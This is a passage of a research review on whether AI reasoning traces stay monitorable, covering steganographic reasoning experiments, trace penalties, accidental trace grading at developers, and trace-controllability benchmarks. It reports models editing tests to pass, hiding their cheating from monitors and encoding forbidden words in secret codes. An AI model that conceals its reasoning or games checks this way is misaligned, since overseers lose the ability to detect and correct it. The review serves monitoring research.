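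Models quickly learned encoded reasoning and messaging separately but mostly failed to combine them. In one set of reinforcement learning runs, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had to keep track of a value that was either 0 or 1 over five steps. It learned encoded reasoning almost at once and messaging within about a hundred training steps. On steganographic reasoning, which combines the two, it was still at 69% accuracy after 760 training steps, where guessing would give 50%. It got the first value right and was near chance from the third onwards. Schulz and colleagues suspect that it worked out the first value or two internally and then wrote them down, which requires only messaging.

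Supervised fine-tuning was more successful, because the researchers could show the models finished examples. Models that learned steganographic reasoning needed between 2.4 and 20 times as many training steps as they did for messaging. In several combinations of model and task, the model did not learn it within the budget. Schulz and colleagues think this is difficult because the network has to read its last hidden value, update it, hide the new one and continue the innocent answer, all in a single pass. They did not design their experiments to test this explanation.

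The one clear exception was a packing puzzle that called for a long list of arbitrary trial solutions. When this was the innocent task, models could reason covertly much more easily. GPT-5.5 did so after seeing examples in its prompt, and answered the hidden problem correctly 92% of the time, compared with 46% when it wrote no working. A large Qwen model learned to do so through reinforcement learning, with a reward for the hidden task that depended only on the final answer. It still recorded every intermediate value correctly, because the record helped it get the answer right. However, its prompt had supplied the method of hiding, and the monitor rated its text as fairly suspicious.

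These results count against the most worrying form of transfer. If practice at hiding messages does not teach a model to reason covertly even in the outputs it practised on, there is little reason to expect it to reason covertly in its trace. The packing puzzle weakens this argument somewhat, since agents make many arbitrary choices when they write code, such as variable names. Schulz and colleagues also trained mostly small and mid-sized models, and only showed examples to the frontier models. Within each setting, the more capable model was the one that learned steganographic reasoning.

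Their experiments also include a better test for hidden working than rewording. They changed one hidden value partway through a model's text and checked what followed. Some of the successful models carried the error forward, which suggests that they were reading the hidden values and not just writing them. Others lost track of the values, and no successful model recovered the true ones beyond the first three or four steps. Rewording would miss the hidden information if it lay in which options the model listed, because a careful paraphrase would list the same options.

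Hiding a short message is easier than reasoning covertly, and the skill might carry over from outputs to traces even in a model that can't reason covertly. A fairly small experiment could test this. Researchers could train one model to hide messages in its outputs and another on the same outputs without the messages, then turn thinking back on in both. They could check whether either model hides messages in its traces unprompted, then ask both to hide one there. The second model serves as a control, because any fine-tuning might change how well a model follows instructions in its trace.

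So far, models have been shown to learn new skills in the reasoning trace only when trained on the trace itself. Nishimura-Gasparian fine-tuned models on examples of following instructions within the reasoning. In *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, Skaf, Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues (2025) found that models under training pressure on the trace learned encodings they could apply to new strings. Neither result shows that a model could learn the same skill from training on its outputs.

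### Does Claude separate its thinking from its output?

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research suspects that spillover has already shaped Anthropic's Claude models. In an appendix to Redwood's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026), he guesses that Claude models put significantly less of their reasoning into their traces than OpenAI's models do. He thinks this is largely because Anthropic's training has in effect penalised the traces. Anthropic had accidentally let graders see some traces, but Greenblatt doesn't think those accidents were the main cause. He thinks Claude does not distinguish strongly between its thinking and its output, and sometimes does its thinking in the output, so ordinary training on outputs would shape the traces too.

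If Claude often reasons in its replies, graders who see only the replies are still grading reasoning. Penalising a reply in which the model considers cutting corners would teach it not to write that kind of reasoning in replies. If the model treats the thinking field like a reply, it would stop writing such reasoning there too.

Greenblatt expects the effect to be mainly on the model's propensity to write down its reasoning. The model would write less of the reasoning it doesn't need to write, but it wouldn't get better at doing difficult work without writing it down. This fits what Mitrani and colleagues found in much smaller models.

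The evidence that Claude blurs the two fields is suggestive at best. When the research group Epoch AI ran Claude Opus 4.5 on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, its score was the same whatever its thinking budget. On a contest-style test that allowed only one reply, a bigger budget helped. FrontierMath lets the model work over many turns, and Epoch AI suggested that it may have used the extra turns to make up for a small thinking budget. If so, Claude was reasoning outside the thinking field, but this doesn't show whether training on its replies changed what it writes inside that field.

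Claude Sonnet 4.5 follows instructions about its output far more often than instructions about its reasoning, which suggests that it distinguishes between the two fairly sharply. It might still carry habits of tone and discretion from one to the other, but even if the separation is weak, everything it learns about writing outputs can't apply equally to its reasoning.

Accidental training on traces may also matter more than Greenblatt allows. The post about the number 5 describes how Claude would surprisingly readily think in Spanish on request, or think about cute animals and get a sum wrong. The post initially interpreted this as a sign that output training was affecting the trace, but a note added later suggests that accidental training on traces was mostly responsible. A reader tried a similar request on Qwen3-4B, which mostly didn't comply but didn't entirely ignore it.

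Commenters on *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* disagreed about whether the exposed reasoning traces had affected rewards. One argued that the traces were irrelevant because graders could directly check the results of the affected tasks, such as office work and computer use. Another replied that a grader who sees a model state its intent to cheat will probably lower the model's score, even if the grader is only supposed to judge the result.

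Two later models allow a rough comparison, since Anthropic exposed 7.8% of training episodes in this way for Opus 4.7 and far fewer for Opus 4.8. According to one of the commenters, the reduction made no significant difference to how often the model got away with covert sabotage in tests, or to how well monitors could read its traces. That supports Greenblatt's view that the accidents weren't the main cause. However, Opus 4.8 also had less control over its traces than other recent Claude models, as one would expect if grading them had given Claude some of that control. The two models surely differ in other ways, so neither inference is strong.

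Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* reports that graders had seen traces during some of OpenAI's training too. This weakens the contrast with OpenAI, which the original post had praised for apparently keeping its traces free of such pressure.

Some rival explanations don't involve spillover from reinforcement learning. Developers usually teach a model to follow instructions before they train it to reason at length, and that early instruction tuning may still affect its reasoning traces. On this account, a trace resembles an ordinary reply because the model first learned to write ordinary replies and later training never fully changed its style.

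Another possibility is that Claude learned its style of reasoning from examples. *Are models like Opus 4.6 doing a similar thing to o1/o3 when reasoning?* observes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces were much more readable than those of OpenAI's o1, and suggests that Anthropic may have fine-tuned Sonnet on unusually legible reasoning. Later Claude models were trained on traces from earlier models whose reasoning Anthropic had graded, so they could have inherited the effects of that grading even if their own reasoning was never graded.

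Legible examples would explain why Claude's traces are easy to read, but not why they leave things out, as Greenblatt claims they do. He suggests that the starting data could explain the omissions too. The examples Anthropic used to start off the model's reasoning may have included cases where a model was clearly working something out but didn't write it in its thinking. Claude could have learned directly from these examples to leave out reasoning, and then done so widely.

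Anthropic could distinguish between these explanations by comparing versions of one model saved at different points in training. If the starting data is responsible, the omissions should be present before reinforcement learning begins. If weak separation is responsible, they should increase as the model trains on its outputs, especially for what output graders penalise. The test would need a training run in which no grader saw a trace, because grading traces directly could produce the same increase.

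## What happens when the reasoning trace itself is graded

Trace pressure is a reward or penalty computed on the reasoning trace itself. Its direct effects on the trace can be compared with spillover, the indirect effect of a penalty on the final output.

In the worksheet example, suppose the grader ignores the output and subtracts 1 whenever the trace mentions the printed answer. A candid trace then earns 0 and a silent one earns 1, and the gradient on the candid logit is

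0.8 × 0.2 × (0 − 1) = −0.16

The output penalty gave −0.112, so the two are fairly close at the start, but they differ more later. Pressure from the output penalty fades once the model learns to mention the printed answer in its trace and leave it out of its output. Changing the output can't reduce pressure from the trace penalty, which lasts until the traces stop mentioning the printed answer or mention it in a way the grader misses.

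### Penalising traces that admit to cheating

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga et al., March 2025) was the first paper to show experimentally that a model whose reasoning trace is graded can hide its intention to cheat and keep cheating.

While training what was then its most advanced model on coding tasks, OpenAI used a weaker model, GPT-4o, to check its attempts for reward hacking. The model in training had found two tricks that got past the tests in nearly every task. GPT-4o caught 60% of these hacks when it saw only the model's actions and outputs, and 95% when it also saw the reasoning traces. When a monitor catches this many hacks, it is tempting to make its verdict part of the reward.

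The researchers trained a less advanced agent on tasks where it had to make failing tests pass. They instructed it in the prompt not to edit the tests, but the software allowed it to. An attempt counted as cheating if it passed all the tests but failed at least one after the researchers restored the original tests. In one run, the agent only had to pass the tests to earn its reward. In the other, it also had to avoid being flagged by GPT-4o, which read only the trace.

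The agent in the first run cheated more and more and was open about it. By halfway through training, GPT-4o caught almost every case. The pressure led the agent in the second run to cheat less and write more genuine solutions. But it still cheated at a significant rate, and the share of its cheating that GPT-4o caught fell to nearly zero. In a typical trace, the agent considered a few ways to fix the problem and some files to check, then changed a test so that it would pass.

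Trace pressure helped at first and led to concealment later. Baker and colleagues also let each agent try a problem up to 32 times, until GPT-4o accepted an attempt. Early in training, the agent under trace pressure produced more genuine solutions this way than the agent without it, and no more undetected cheating. About a quarter of the way through, its undetected cheating began to climb quickly, while the other agent's stayed low. A developer who could count the real cheating would stop training at that point. Most developers can't, so they can't tell from a falling number of flags whether the model has stopped cheating or has only stopped writing about it.

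This cheating took almost no planning, so the agent could easily leave it out of the trace. The monitor was also unusually easy to evade because it wasn't shown the edited tests. Baker and colleagues note that more complex hacks may be much harder to carry out without reasoning about them openly. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to leave out an admission. The small Qwen models seem to have learned the same thing when only their summaries were penalized. So for simple shortcuts, penalizing the trace and penalizing the output can lead to much the same omission.

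Baker and colleagues list weaker pressures that could have a similar effect. One is that training on outputs may also change the traces, because the same weights produce both. Another can arise even when the trace isn't rewarded. When the monitor flagged a hack during OpenAI's training run, staff used the flag to find and fix the flaw that had made it possible. The monitor would miss hacks that the trace didn't mention, so training could go on reinforcing them. The researchers had found no evidence that this was happening.

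### Penalising words that the task needs

A model can leave an admission out of its reasoning trace and do the task just as well. But if the penalized words carry information the task requires, the model has to give up some accuracy, accept the penalty or write the information another way. *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* tested this with three tasks. Each task rewarded correct answers, and a simple program reduced the reward when it found forbidden words or symbols in the trace.

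| Task | Forbidden in the trace | What the model wrote instead |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying two numbers | Words and symbols for multiplication | Other words or symbols with the same meaning |
| Tracking a coin through a series of flips | The names of its two sides | Two arbitrary letters |
| Answering questions about what characters in a story think or intend | The characters' names | Nicknames and other stand-ins |

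In the multiplication task, the researchers twice extended the list of forbidden terms, to about 70, and each time the model found one that wasn't on it. A human reader would hardly notice the change. In the coin task, the letters had no obvious connection to the words they replaced, and different runs settled on different pairs. This code was also harder to learn. Only one of the three runs in the final version of the experiment arrived at a working code within six hours of training.

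To test whether the model was using its letters, the researchers wrote the start of the trace themselves, always using the same letter for the coin's first position, whatever the true answer was. Accuracy fell from 98% to about 55%. When they wrote the same opening without a letter, accuracy stayed at 98%. A fixed letter should be right about half the time, so a model that relied on it completely would score about 50%. The letters evidently carried the information that the forbidden words would have.

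To test whether the habit would extend to new words, the researchers penalised one set of names during training on the story task, then tested the model on stories that also contained other names. Stand-ins for both sets appeared almost as soon as the penalties began. At first the model nearly stopped using real names and did worse on the questions. Its performance recovered as it used more stand-ins, and it ended up using a mixture of stand-ins and real names. The model couldn't have memorised replacements for names it had never seen, so it had learned a general way of avoiding names.

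This is broader than memorising a codebook, but still narrow, because the new words were of the same kind as the old ones and came up in the same kind of story. The researchers worry that penalising something trivial, such as swearing, might teach a model to conceal more serious things, but they didn't test that. Mitrani and colleagues later showed that the effects of a trace penalty can carry over to new tasks, though in their study the model carried over a habit of not mentioning a leak rather than a code.

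The set-up also made substitution more likely than it might be elsewhere. For the multiplication and coin tasks, the researchers introduced the penalties only after the model had started to learn the task, because codes seemed easier to discover at that point. They also penalised very short responses, so that the model couldn't avoid the other penalties by not reasoning at all. The models were small, with 3 billion parameters in two of the tasks and 7 billion in the third.

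The biggest limitation is the monitor, which searches for words and so can't recognise a synonym. A language model would probably work out the coin letters in a few lines. The paper calls this reasoning steganographic because its monitor missed it, but Schulz and colleagues class it as encoded reasoning that remains legible, not as reasoning hidden inside innocent text.

A penalty on the output alone gives a model much less reason to encode its reasoning than a penalty on the trace does. If the grader penalizes the words "heads" and "tails" only in the final answer, the model can reason in ordinary words and change only how it writes the answer.

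### Google's analysis of a small training run

In its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), Google analysed an existing small run that wasn't part of any production model to estimate what training on the chain of thought does. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Over the course of training, features of the model's solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common in relative terms, while words to do with hacking became 61% less common. The share of reward hacks that the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

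If the number of hacks rose by 26%, as suspicious features did, every 100 hacks at the start would have become 126 by the end. About 11 of the original 100 were silent, compared with about 46 of the 126. Silent hacks would therefore have roughly quadrupled, while openly acknowledged ones would have fallen by only about a tenth, from 89 to 80.

The share of hacks the model acknowledged fell by a tenth, far less than the 61% fall in hacking vocabulary. Perhaps the model also stopped using those words in traces where it didn't hack, or perhaps it kept acknowledging hacks in milder language. In the second case, a keyword search would lose much more of its ability to detect hacks than a monitor that reads for meaning. Either way, the model still acknowledged almost two thirds of its hacks at the end, so monitoring failed much less completely than in Baker and colleagues' experiment, where detection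 was near zero.

Google also did a comparable run in which the thoughts were hidden from the grader. The model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant throughout that run. This is good evidence that grading the trace caused the decline in the first run, since reinforcement learning alone would have affected both runs.

The second run also provides evidence about spillover. It trained the model on its outputs, yet the model kept mentioning its hacks. This is evidence against the idea that any reward on outputs makes reasoning less candid. It is weaker evidence against spillover from a penalty on disclosure, unless the graders in that run marked outputs down for revealing a hack. If they didn't, the model had little pressure to hide its hacks in its outputs, so there was little concealment that could spill over into its reasoning.

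### Accidental grading at Anthropic and OpenAI

Developers have also graded traces by accident, when the grader's input included them. The grader may have ignored them, as one commenter on Claude's training argued.

In the best-known case, Anthropic disclosed in its *Alignment Risk Update* (7 April 2026) that about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's training episodes had exposed the model's reasoning to the reward. According to Redwood Research, the technical error responsible also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time. An earlier, separate error had exposed Opus 4.6's reasoning in less than 0.01% of episodes, mostly near the end of training. Claude Opus 4's reasoning had been exposed too, apparently because Anthropic hadn't decided how much it wanted to avoid this.

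In December 2025, between Opus 4 and Opus 4.6, Anthropic (2025) updated the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 to clarify that it was continuing its practice of not training on the chain of thought. The policy clearly didn't ensure that every training environment followed it. The matter wasn't over in April either, since *Anthropic Risk Report*, a review by thezvi, describes the company's August 2026 report as covering the exposure of reasoning to grading pressure "Quite a Lot".

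The 8% wasn't spread evenly across the model's training. A comment on Redwood Research's post quotes Anthropic as saying the error was limited to computer use through a graphical interface, office tasks and a small set of science and engineering environments. If Anthropic trained the model on few other environments of these kinds, the error affected much more than 8% of the training in those areas. Any change in the model's reasoning should then be easiest to find there, and a test on mathematics or ordinary coding might miss it.

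OpenAI built a system to detect trace grading, ran it over past training runs, and found cases in its own models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, graders that could see the reasoning scored 1.5% of the attempts. OpenAI concluded that this was unlikely to have had a substantial effect on monitorability. It shared an early draft of its findings with Redwood Research, which mostly agreed in its review.

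OpenAI's two main pieces of evidence were that graders that could see the reasoning gave much the same scores as graders that couldn't, and that a general score for monitorability stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant to check the effect on this monitorability score and found none, but it didn't do the same for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Redwood Research's reviewer estimated that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident had raised about deploying the models.

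These tests could still miss effects that are too small or too specific. Even two graders that can't see the reasoning may disagree about 3% of the time if their prompts differ slightly, so OpenAI's comparison couldn't rule out that seeing the reasoning changed 1% of the scores.

### Why a small exposure can leave no visible effect

The worksheet example shows how a weak pressure can go unnoticed for a long time. The numbers are again invented. Let graders see the trace in 8% of attempts, and let them take off 0.1, not 1, when it mentions the printed answer. Nobody penalises the output. On average, a candid trace then earns 0.08 × 0.1 = 0.008 less than a silent one, and the first gradient is

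0.8 × 0.2 × (−0.008) = −0.00128

After 100 steps with a learning rate of 1, the share of candid traces falls from 80% to about 78%. A developer who compared 500 traces from before training with 500 from afterwards would probably not detect the drop, because the standard error of the difference is about 2.6 percentage points. But the share keeps falling, and most traces are silent after a little over 800 steps, compared with seven steps when every attempt receives the full penalty of 1.

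So if no effect is visible, training may simply have ended before one appeared. The size of the effect depends roughly on the strength of the pressure multiplied by the amount of training, an approximation that Redwood Research's reviewer also uses. If the standard deviation in reward due to the trace is one ten-thousandth of the total standard deviation, then training on a million attempts should change the trace about as much as training on 100 attempts where the reward depends entirely on the trace. The reviewer expects this to hold for simple forms of reinforcement learning with small steps, and knows of no strong evidence against it.

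The size of the effect relative to the overall variation in reward matters because methods like DeepSeek's divide by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group. The worksheet model always gets the sum right, so in an exposed group rewards differ only because of the grader's reaction to the trace. A candid trace then has an advantage of −0.5 and a silent one +2, whether the grader takes off 0.1 or a full point. With exposure still at 8%, silent traces would be in the majority after about 40 steps instead of 800. On a harder task, where some attempts succeed and others fail, most of the variation would come from those outcomes, and the grader's slight reaction would again have little effect. An accidental exposure might therefore do the most damage on tasks the model has already mastered.

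Small percentages are hard to dismiss because frontier models undergo so much training. The reviewer supposes that GPT-5.4 Thinking's reinforcement learning might have involved ten trillion tokens. If graders that could see the trace scored 1.5% of those tokens, and the trace changed their score in 1% of those cases, it would have affected about 1.5 billion tokens. That may be more reinforcement learning than in almost any published study of how quickly training damages monitorability.

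OpenAI tried to address this with experiments that deliberately graded traces. All but one graded more traces than were graded in training any of the released models, and the properties OpenAI examined didn't change substantially. The reviewer finds this convincing for those properties, including how confident the reasoning sounded. But training may change different properties at very different speeds, and the experiments didn't cover the ones the reviewer worries about most.

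One such property is whether a model ever mentions wanting power. Suppose it does so in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader lowers its score only in those cases. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, that would be 1.5% × 0.1%, or 15 attempts in every million (the review gives a figure ten times as high, apparently because of a multiplication error). The model could learn to stop mentioning it while the rest of its reasoning stayed the same, and a general monitorability score would barely change. Because these statements are rare, the model would learn this more slowly, as in the earlier example where nearly all traces were candid, but their disappearance would also be very hard to notice.

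The reviewer puts the chance that the accident made the models suppress this kind of statement at perhaps 3%. Even if it did, a model's reasoning would probably still show when it was trying to do something harmful. But early evidence that the model had bad aims would be lost, and later models trained on its outputs could pick up the problem without anyone having noticed it.

Redwood Research's reviewer also warns against focusing too much on these accidents, because spillover from outputs and training on earlier models' text could plausibly harm monitorability more. In the worksheet example, the output penalty initially created a gap of 0.7 between candid and silent traces, almost 90 times the gap from the accidental exposure. The smaller gap would remain even if the outputs became more discreet.

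## Measuring control over the trace and testing for transfer

In the experiments so far, models learned to keep one subject out of their reasoning traces, or to write about it in other words. CoT controllability is broader because it covers almost any instruction about the trace, such as to reason without commas. If training a model to obscure its outputs gives it general control over its trace, its CoT controllability should rise.

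Most published scores come from two sets of tests, ReasonIF and CoTControl. The scores give some idea of how much control models have over their traces after extensive training on their outputs, but neither set tests directly for transfer.

### A problem and a rule for the reasoning

In both suites, as Nishimura-Gasparian describes them, the prompt contains a problem to solve and an instruction about what the model's reasoning should look like. Kwon, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonIF*, paired 300 questions with six kinds of instruction. The questions range from school arithmetic to graduate-level science. The model has to do one of the following in its trace:

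- reason in a given language
- stay under a word limit
- finish with a set disclaimer
- wrap everything in JSON, a data format that programmers use
- write only in capitals
- avoid commas

A program extracts the trace and scores it 1 if it follows the instruction and 0 if it doesn't. The model's score is the average across traces. Kwon and colleagues record accuracy separately, so solving the problem correctly doesn't affect this score.

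CoTControl is much larger, with more than 13,000 tasks according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). Each task combines a problem from an existing benchmark with one instruction, such as to avoid certain keywords relevant to the problem, use only lowercase letters, or add a given word to every sentence. Researchers usually sort these instructions into suppression (leaving something out), addition and style.

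The pass-or-fail scoring is strict. In one of Nishimura-Gasparian's examples, gpt-oss-120b reasoned in lower case as instructed, except for one capital letter. In another, gpt-oss-20b avoided the word "overlap" until the very end of its trace. Both attempts counted as failures, although both models clearly had some control over their reasoning.

Strict scoring also makes long traces much less likely to pass. Suppose a model breaks the rule at random on one token in 500. About 61% of its 250-token traces would pass, compared with 14% of its 1,000-token traces and less than 1% of its 2,500-token traces. A model could therefore get a better score just by writing less.

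Researchers also score the tests differently, so scores from different studies can't safely be compared. Nishimura-Gasparian used 900 of the CoTControl questions and let models use synonyms for the forbidden words. Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis gave partial credit in *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026).

### The gap between outputs and traces

Kwon and colleagues also tested models on the same questions and rules, but told them to write out their reasoning in the final output and apply the rule there. On average, six open models complied 57.3% of the time in their outputs and 15.6% of the time in their traces. The best, a large Qwen3 model, complied 78.7% of the time in its outputs and 25.0% in its traces. When the rule was to write in capitals or in JSON, every model scored zero in its trace.

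Even 15.6% overstates how well the models control their traces. Of the 52 language instructions in the dataset, 14 ask for English, which most of these models would probably use anyway for a question in English. Kwon and colleagues also set the word limits so that about a fifth of gpt-oss-120b's ordinary traces would meet them. A model that ignored every instruction could therefore score about 8%.

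Like the gap reported for Claude Sonnet 4.5, this gap suggests that skill at shaping outputs has not fully carried over to traces. Van Deventer and colleagues describe the same pattern in earlier results from CoTControl.

In one exception, DeepSeek-R1 followed the language instruction in its trace every time, which was its only perfect score. DeepSeek had rewarded this model's traces for staying in the intended language. This is one model and one kind of instruction, but the result is what we would expect if control over the trace came mainly from training on the trace.

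The comparison between the two texts isn't quite fair, though. When the rule applies to reasoning in the final output, the model has usually already solved the problem in its trace and only has to write up the solution in the right format. When the rule applies to the trace, the model has to follow it while still solving the problem. This extra difficulty may explain some of the gap, even if the model treats both kinds of text alike.

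The results for harder problems suggest that difficulty matters. Models followed fewer instructions in their traces on the datasets where they got fewer answers right. The average correlation was 0.78, although each model contributed only five datasets. For the large Qwen3 model, the gap between output and trace was 70 percentage points on school arithmetic but only 26 on AIME, a mathematics competition. Its compliance in outputs must have dropped by more than 40 points, unless it controlled its traces better on the harder problems, contrary to the general pattern. A better comparison would turn the trace off and make the model solve the problem in its final output while following the rule.

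The gap also doesn't show whether any skill transferred. Without the training on outputs, models might have controlled their traces only 9% of the time instead of 15.6%. To find out, researchers could compare a model like DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned to reason without first being taught to follow instructions, with a version that was taught to follow them first.

A more basic limitation is that the training behind these scores taught models to follow users' instructions, whereas training a model to obscure its outputs teaches it to withhold something from the reader, usually without an instruction to do so. The gap is therefore poor evidence about whether learning to withhold information in outputs carries over to reasoning.

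### Scores for released models

OpenAI has published the most scores, but it has changed the way it reports them. The table groups them by which traces they cover.

| Model | Traces that met the instruction | Traces counted | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.6% | All lengths | Nishimura-Gasparian, April 2026 |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.0% | All lengths | Nishimura-Gasparian, April 2026 |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.4% | All lengths | Nishimura-Gasparian, April 2026 |
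| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.2% | 10,000 characters | OpenAI, March 2026 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.3% | 10,000 characters | OpenAI, March 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% | 750 to 1,250 tokens | OpenAI, September 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% | 750 to 1,250 tokens | OpenAI, September 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% | 750 to 1,250 tokens | OpenAI, September 2026 |

The measurement method can greatly change a model's score. GPT-5.2 scores 15.4% on average but 0.2% on traces of 10,000 characters, which is roughly 2,500 tokens of English. The table shows control rising across the first three models, barely changing between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 on long traces, and rising very sharply between GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The drop in the table after GPT-5.2's 15.4% therefore doesn't mean that control collapsed and later recovered.

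The last of these is hard to explain away because the increase in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) appears in all three sets of questions and all eight types of instruction. Comparing traces of similar length also removes the advantage Astra would otherwise get from writing less. It could even put Astra at a disadvantage, since a model that is usually brief may write 1,000 tokens only when a problem is hard.

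OpenAI gives an example in which the three newest models had to solve a physics problem while alternating upper- and lowercase letters in their traces, without mentioning the instruction. All three got the right answer. GPT-5.5 reasoned in ordinary capitalization and spent much of its trace considering whether and how to obey. GPT-5.6 Sol replaced most of its words with a line of mathematical symbols, apparently to get around the rule. Astra wrote its whole derivation in alternating case.

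In another example, the models had to answer a trivia question while thinking about something else. Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug near a window, then answered correctly. It could have done this without hiding the answer in the scene, since it may simply have known it. A good score on this kind of instruction therefore partly measures how well a model answers without a chain of thought, and OpenAI found that Astra's control over its trace had increased along with its ability to work without one. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports no evidence that the model can conceal reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text.

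Astra's score also weakens the argument from the gap between outputs and traces. OpenAI says the model's control over its trace rose especially during reinforcement learning, and it is fairly confident that graders put no significant direct pressure on the trace. If that is right, a model can gain a lot of control over its trace without such pressure. Training on outputs is one possible cause, but OpenAI is still investigating.

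Other developers' models may show the same trend. Van Deventer and colleagues found that GLM-5.2, an open model from China, followed half of the instructions about its trace before they gave it any help, although most of their questions were easy. Taylor and colleagues have used the UK AI Security Institute's pre-release tests of frontier models to track the properties that monitoring depends on. The institute's accompanying post of December 2026, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, reports that models have become better at controlling, when asked, what their reasoning shows. A brief search found no comparable scores for Google's Gemini models or for GPT-6.2 Astra.

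### Why a score can mislead

A model might fail one of these tests because it can't follow the instruction, or because it doesn't treat instructions about its trace as binding. When gpt-oss-120b was supposed to reason in French, it wrote that it should do so and then didn't. GPT-5.5 expressed uncertainty about whether to comply. Developers reward models for following users' instructions in their outputs, so a model may have learned that those instructions apply only to outputs.

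This makes a change in the score hard to interpret, because a new model that scores higher may have become more skilful or only more obedient. We also can't tell from a model's obedience how well it would control its trace for its own purposes.

Van Deventer and colleagues found that scores are also low because reasoning models almost always start their traces with the same words. Qwen3-32B gave "Okay" a probability of 99.89% as the first token of its trace without any instruction, and 99.40% with an instruction about the trace. Because "Okay" isn't in all capitals, a model told to reason in capitals usually fails at the first word.

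The instructions made suitable first tokens more likely, but the total probability of those tokens stayed below 0.25%. To test the effect of a different start, the researchers blocked "Okay" and "Alright" as first tokens. Average compliance rose from 7.8% to 25.4% for Qwen3-32B, and from 2.9% to 22.5% for another open model, OLMo-3.1-32B. When the prompt also included an example of a compliant trace, the two models reached 49.0% and 37.4%. With both changes, Qwen3-32B scored 77.5% on reasoning in capitals, compared with nearly zero with the example alone.

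So these models had considerably more control over their traces than their ordinary scores implied. This matters for safety because a model can open with the usual "Okay, let's see" and still leave out the one fact that a monitor needs. A low score on writing in capitals is therefore weak evidence that a model can't mislead a monitor.

Results also differ by type of instruction. Starting the trace with a few compliant words helped models a great deal with many of the addition and style instructions but hardly helped them leave out a word. Across twelve models, those that were good at one addition or style instruction tended to be good at the others, with an average correlation of 0.61. The two suppression instructions correlated with each other at 0.74, but the average correlation between suppression and the other instructions was −0.29. With only twelve models, these figures are rough, but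 they suggest that an overall average mixes at least two abilities. How these abilities relate to monitorability also seems to vary with the instruction and the test.

Suppression is the closest of these to the omission in the earlier experiments, but a model can avoid a word, as in the Heisenberg example, without hiding the idea from a monitor.

Finally, models often discuss the instruction in their traces. Nishimura-Gasparian found that models from the Qwen3.5 and Kimi families do this very often, and others much less. Sometimes the discussion breaks the rule, as when a model writes "I mustn't use the word overlap." A model can also mention the rule while following it, for example by writing in capitals that the user wants capitals. If the model were trying to hide something, a remark like that would alert the monitor. Researchers should therefore report how often models follow an instruction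 without mentioning it, because that is the ability that would help with concealment.

### An experiment that would test transfer

To find out whether obfuscation training gives a model control over its trace, researchers need to vary only the training. They could take two copies of one model and train the first to obscure something in its final outputs. For this they could use Mitrani and colleagues' set-up, which rewards the model for using a leaked answer and penalizes it when its summary mentions having used that answer. They would train the second copy on the same questions, but to follow a neutral format, such as ending every output with a two-line summary. No grader would have access to either copy's trace.

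The researchers measure CoT controllability and output controllability before and after training. Suppose they get these results, which are invented:

| Training on outputs | CoT controllability before | CoT controllability after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obfuscation | 3% | 9% | +6 points |
| Neutral formatting | 3% | 7% | +4 points |

The neutral training produced 4 points, so only 2 of the 6 points are specific to obfuscation. Without the second copy, the researchers would credit obfuscation training with all 6.

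The other 4 points may have come from practice at formatting outputs carrying over to the trace, which would be a less worrying kind of transfer. Or any further training may have raised the score, perhaps by making the traces shorter. Training a third copy only to answer the questions correctly would help separate these explanations. If its score rose from 3% to 4%, about 3 of the 4 points would come from learning the format.

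Output controllability helps to rule out a change in general obedience. If it rises from 60% to 65% in both copies, the copy trained to obfuscate hasn't become more obedient than the other, so general obedience doesn't explain its extra 2 points of trace controllability. If it rises to 70% in the copy trained to obfuscate but only to 65% in the other, the first copy may just have become better at following instructions everywhere.

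A difference of 2 points could easily arise by chance. With 900 test questions for each copy, its standard error would be about 1.3 points, and the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly −0.5 to 4.5. Using 13,000 questions would reduce the standard error to about 0.3 points, but it wouldn't reduce the random variation between training runs, which was noticeable in Mitrani and colleagues' results. If scores from repeated runs of the same training have a standard deviation of about 2 points, the standard error from this variation would be 1.4 points with four runs of each kind and 0.7 with sixteen.

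The first word of the trace could easily distort the result. Blocking two common openings raised Qwen3-32B's compliance by almost 18 points, about nine times the effect in the invented example. If obfuscation training made a model start its traces differently, its score could jump even if it were no better at controlling what follows. To prevent this, researchers could repeat the tests after writing the first few words of a compliant trace for both copies.

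The researchers should also report each type of instruction separately. An average rise of 2 points over eight equally common types could come from a 16-point rise in one type and no change in the other seven. A 16-point rise in leaving out words would be much more worrying than a small improvement in every type. In that case, the neutral training would also need to involve leaving something out, such as teaching the second copy to avoid semicolons in its outputs. Otherwise the researchers couldn't tell whether the effect came from hiding information or from practice at omitting anything.

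A model might also pass a test out of habit. In the worksheet example, a model trained never to disclose the printed answer in its outputs may also have stopped mentioning it in its trace. It would then pass a test with the instruction not to mention the printed answer while reasoning, without controlling its trace. The test instructions should therefore mostly concern subjects that didn't come up in training.

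Researchers can still use the printed answer to tell habit from control by instructing the model to leave it out of the trace on some questions and to mention it there on others. A model with a habit of omitting the answer should follow the first instruction better than before and the second worse. A model that has gained control over its trace should follow both better.

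## Which stages of training raise or lower control over the trace

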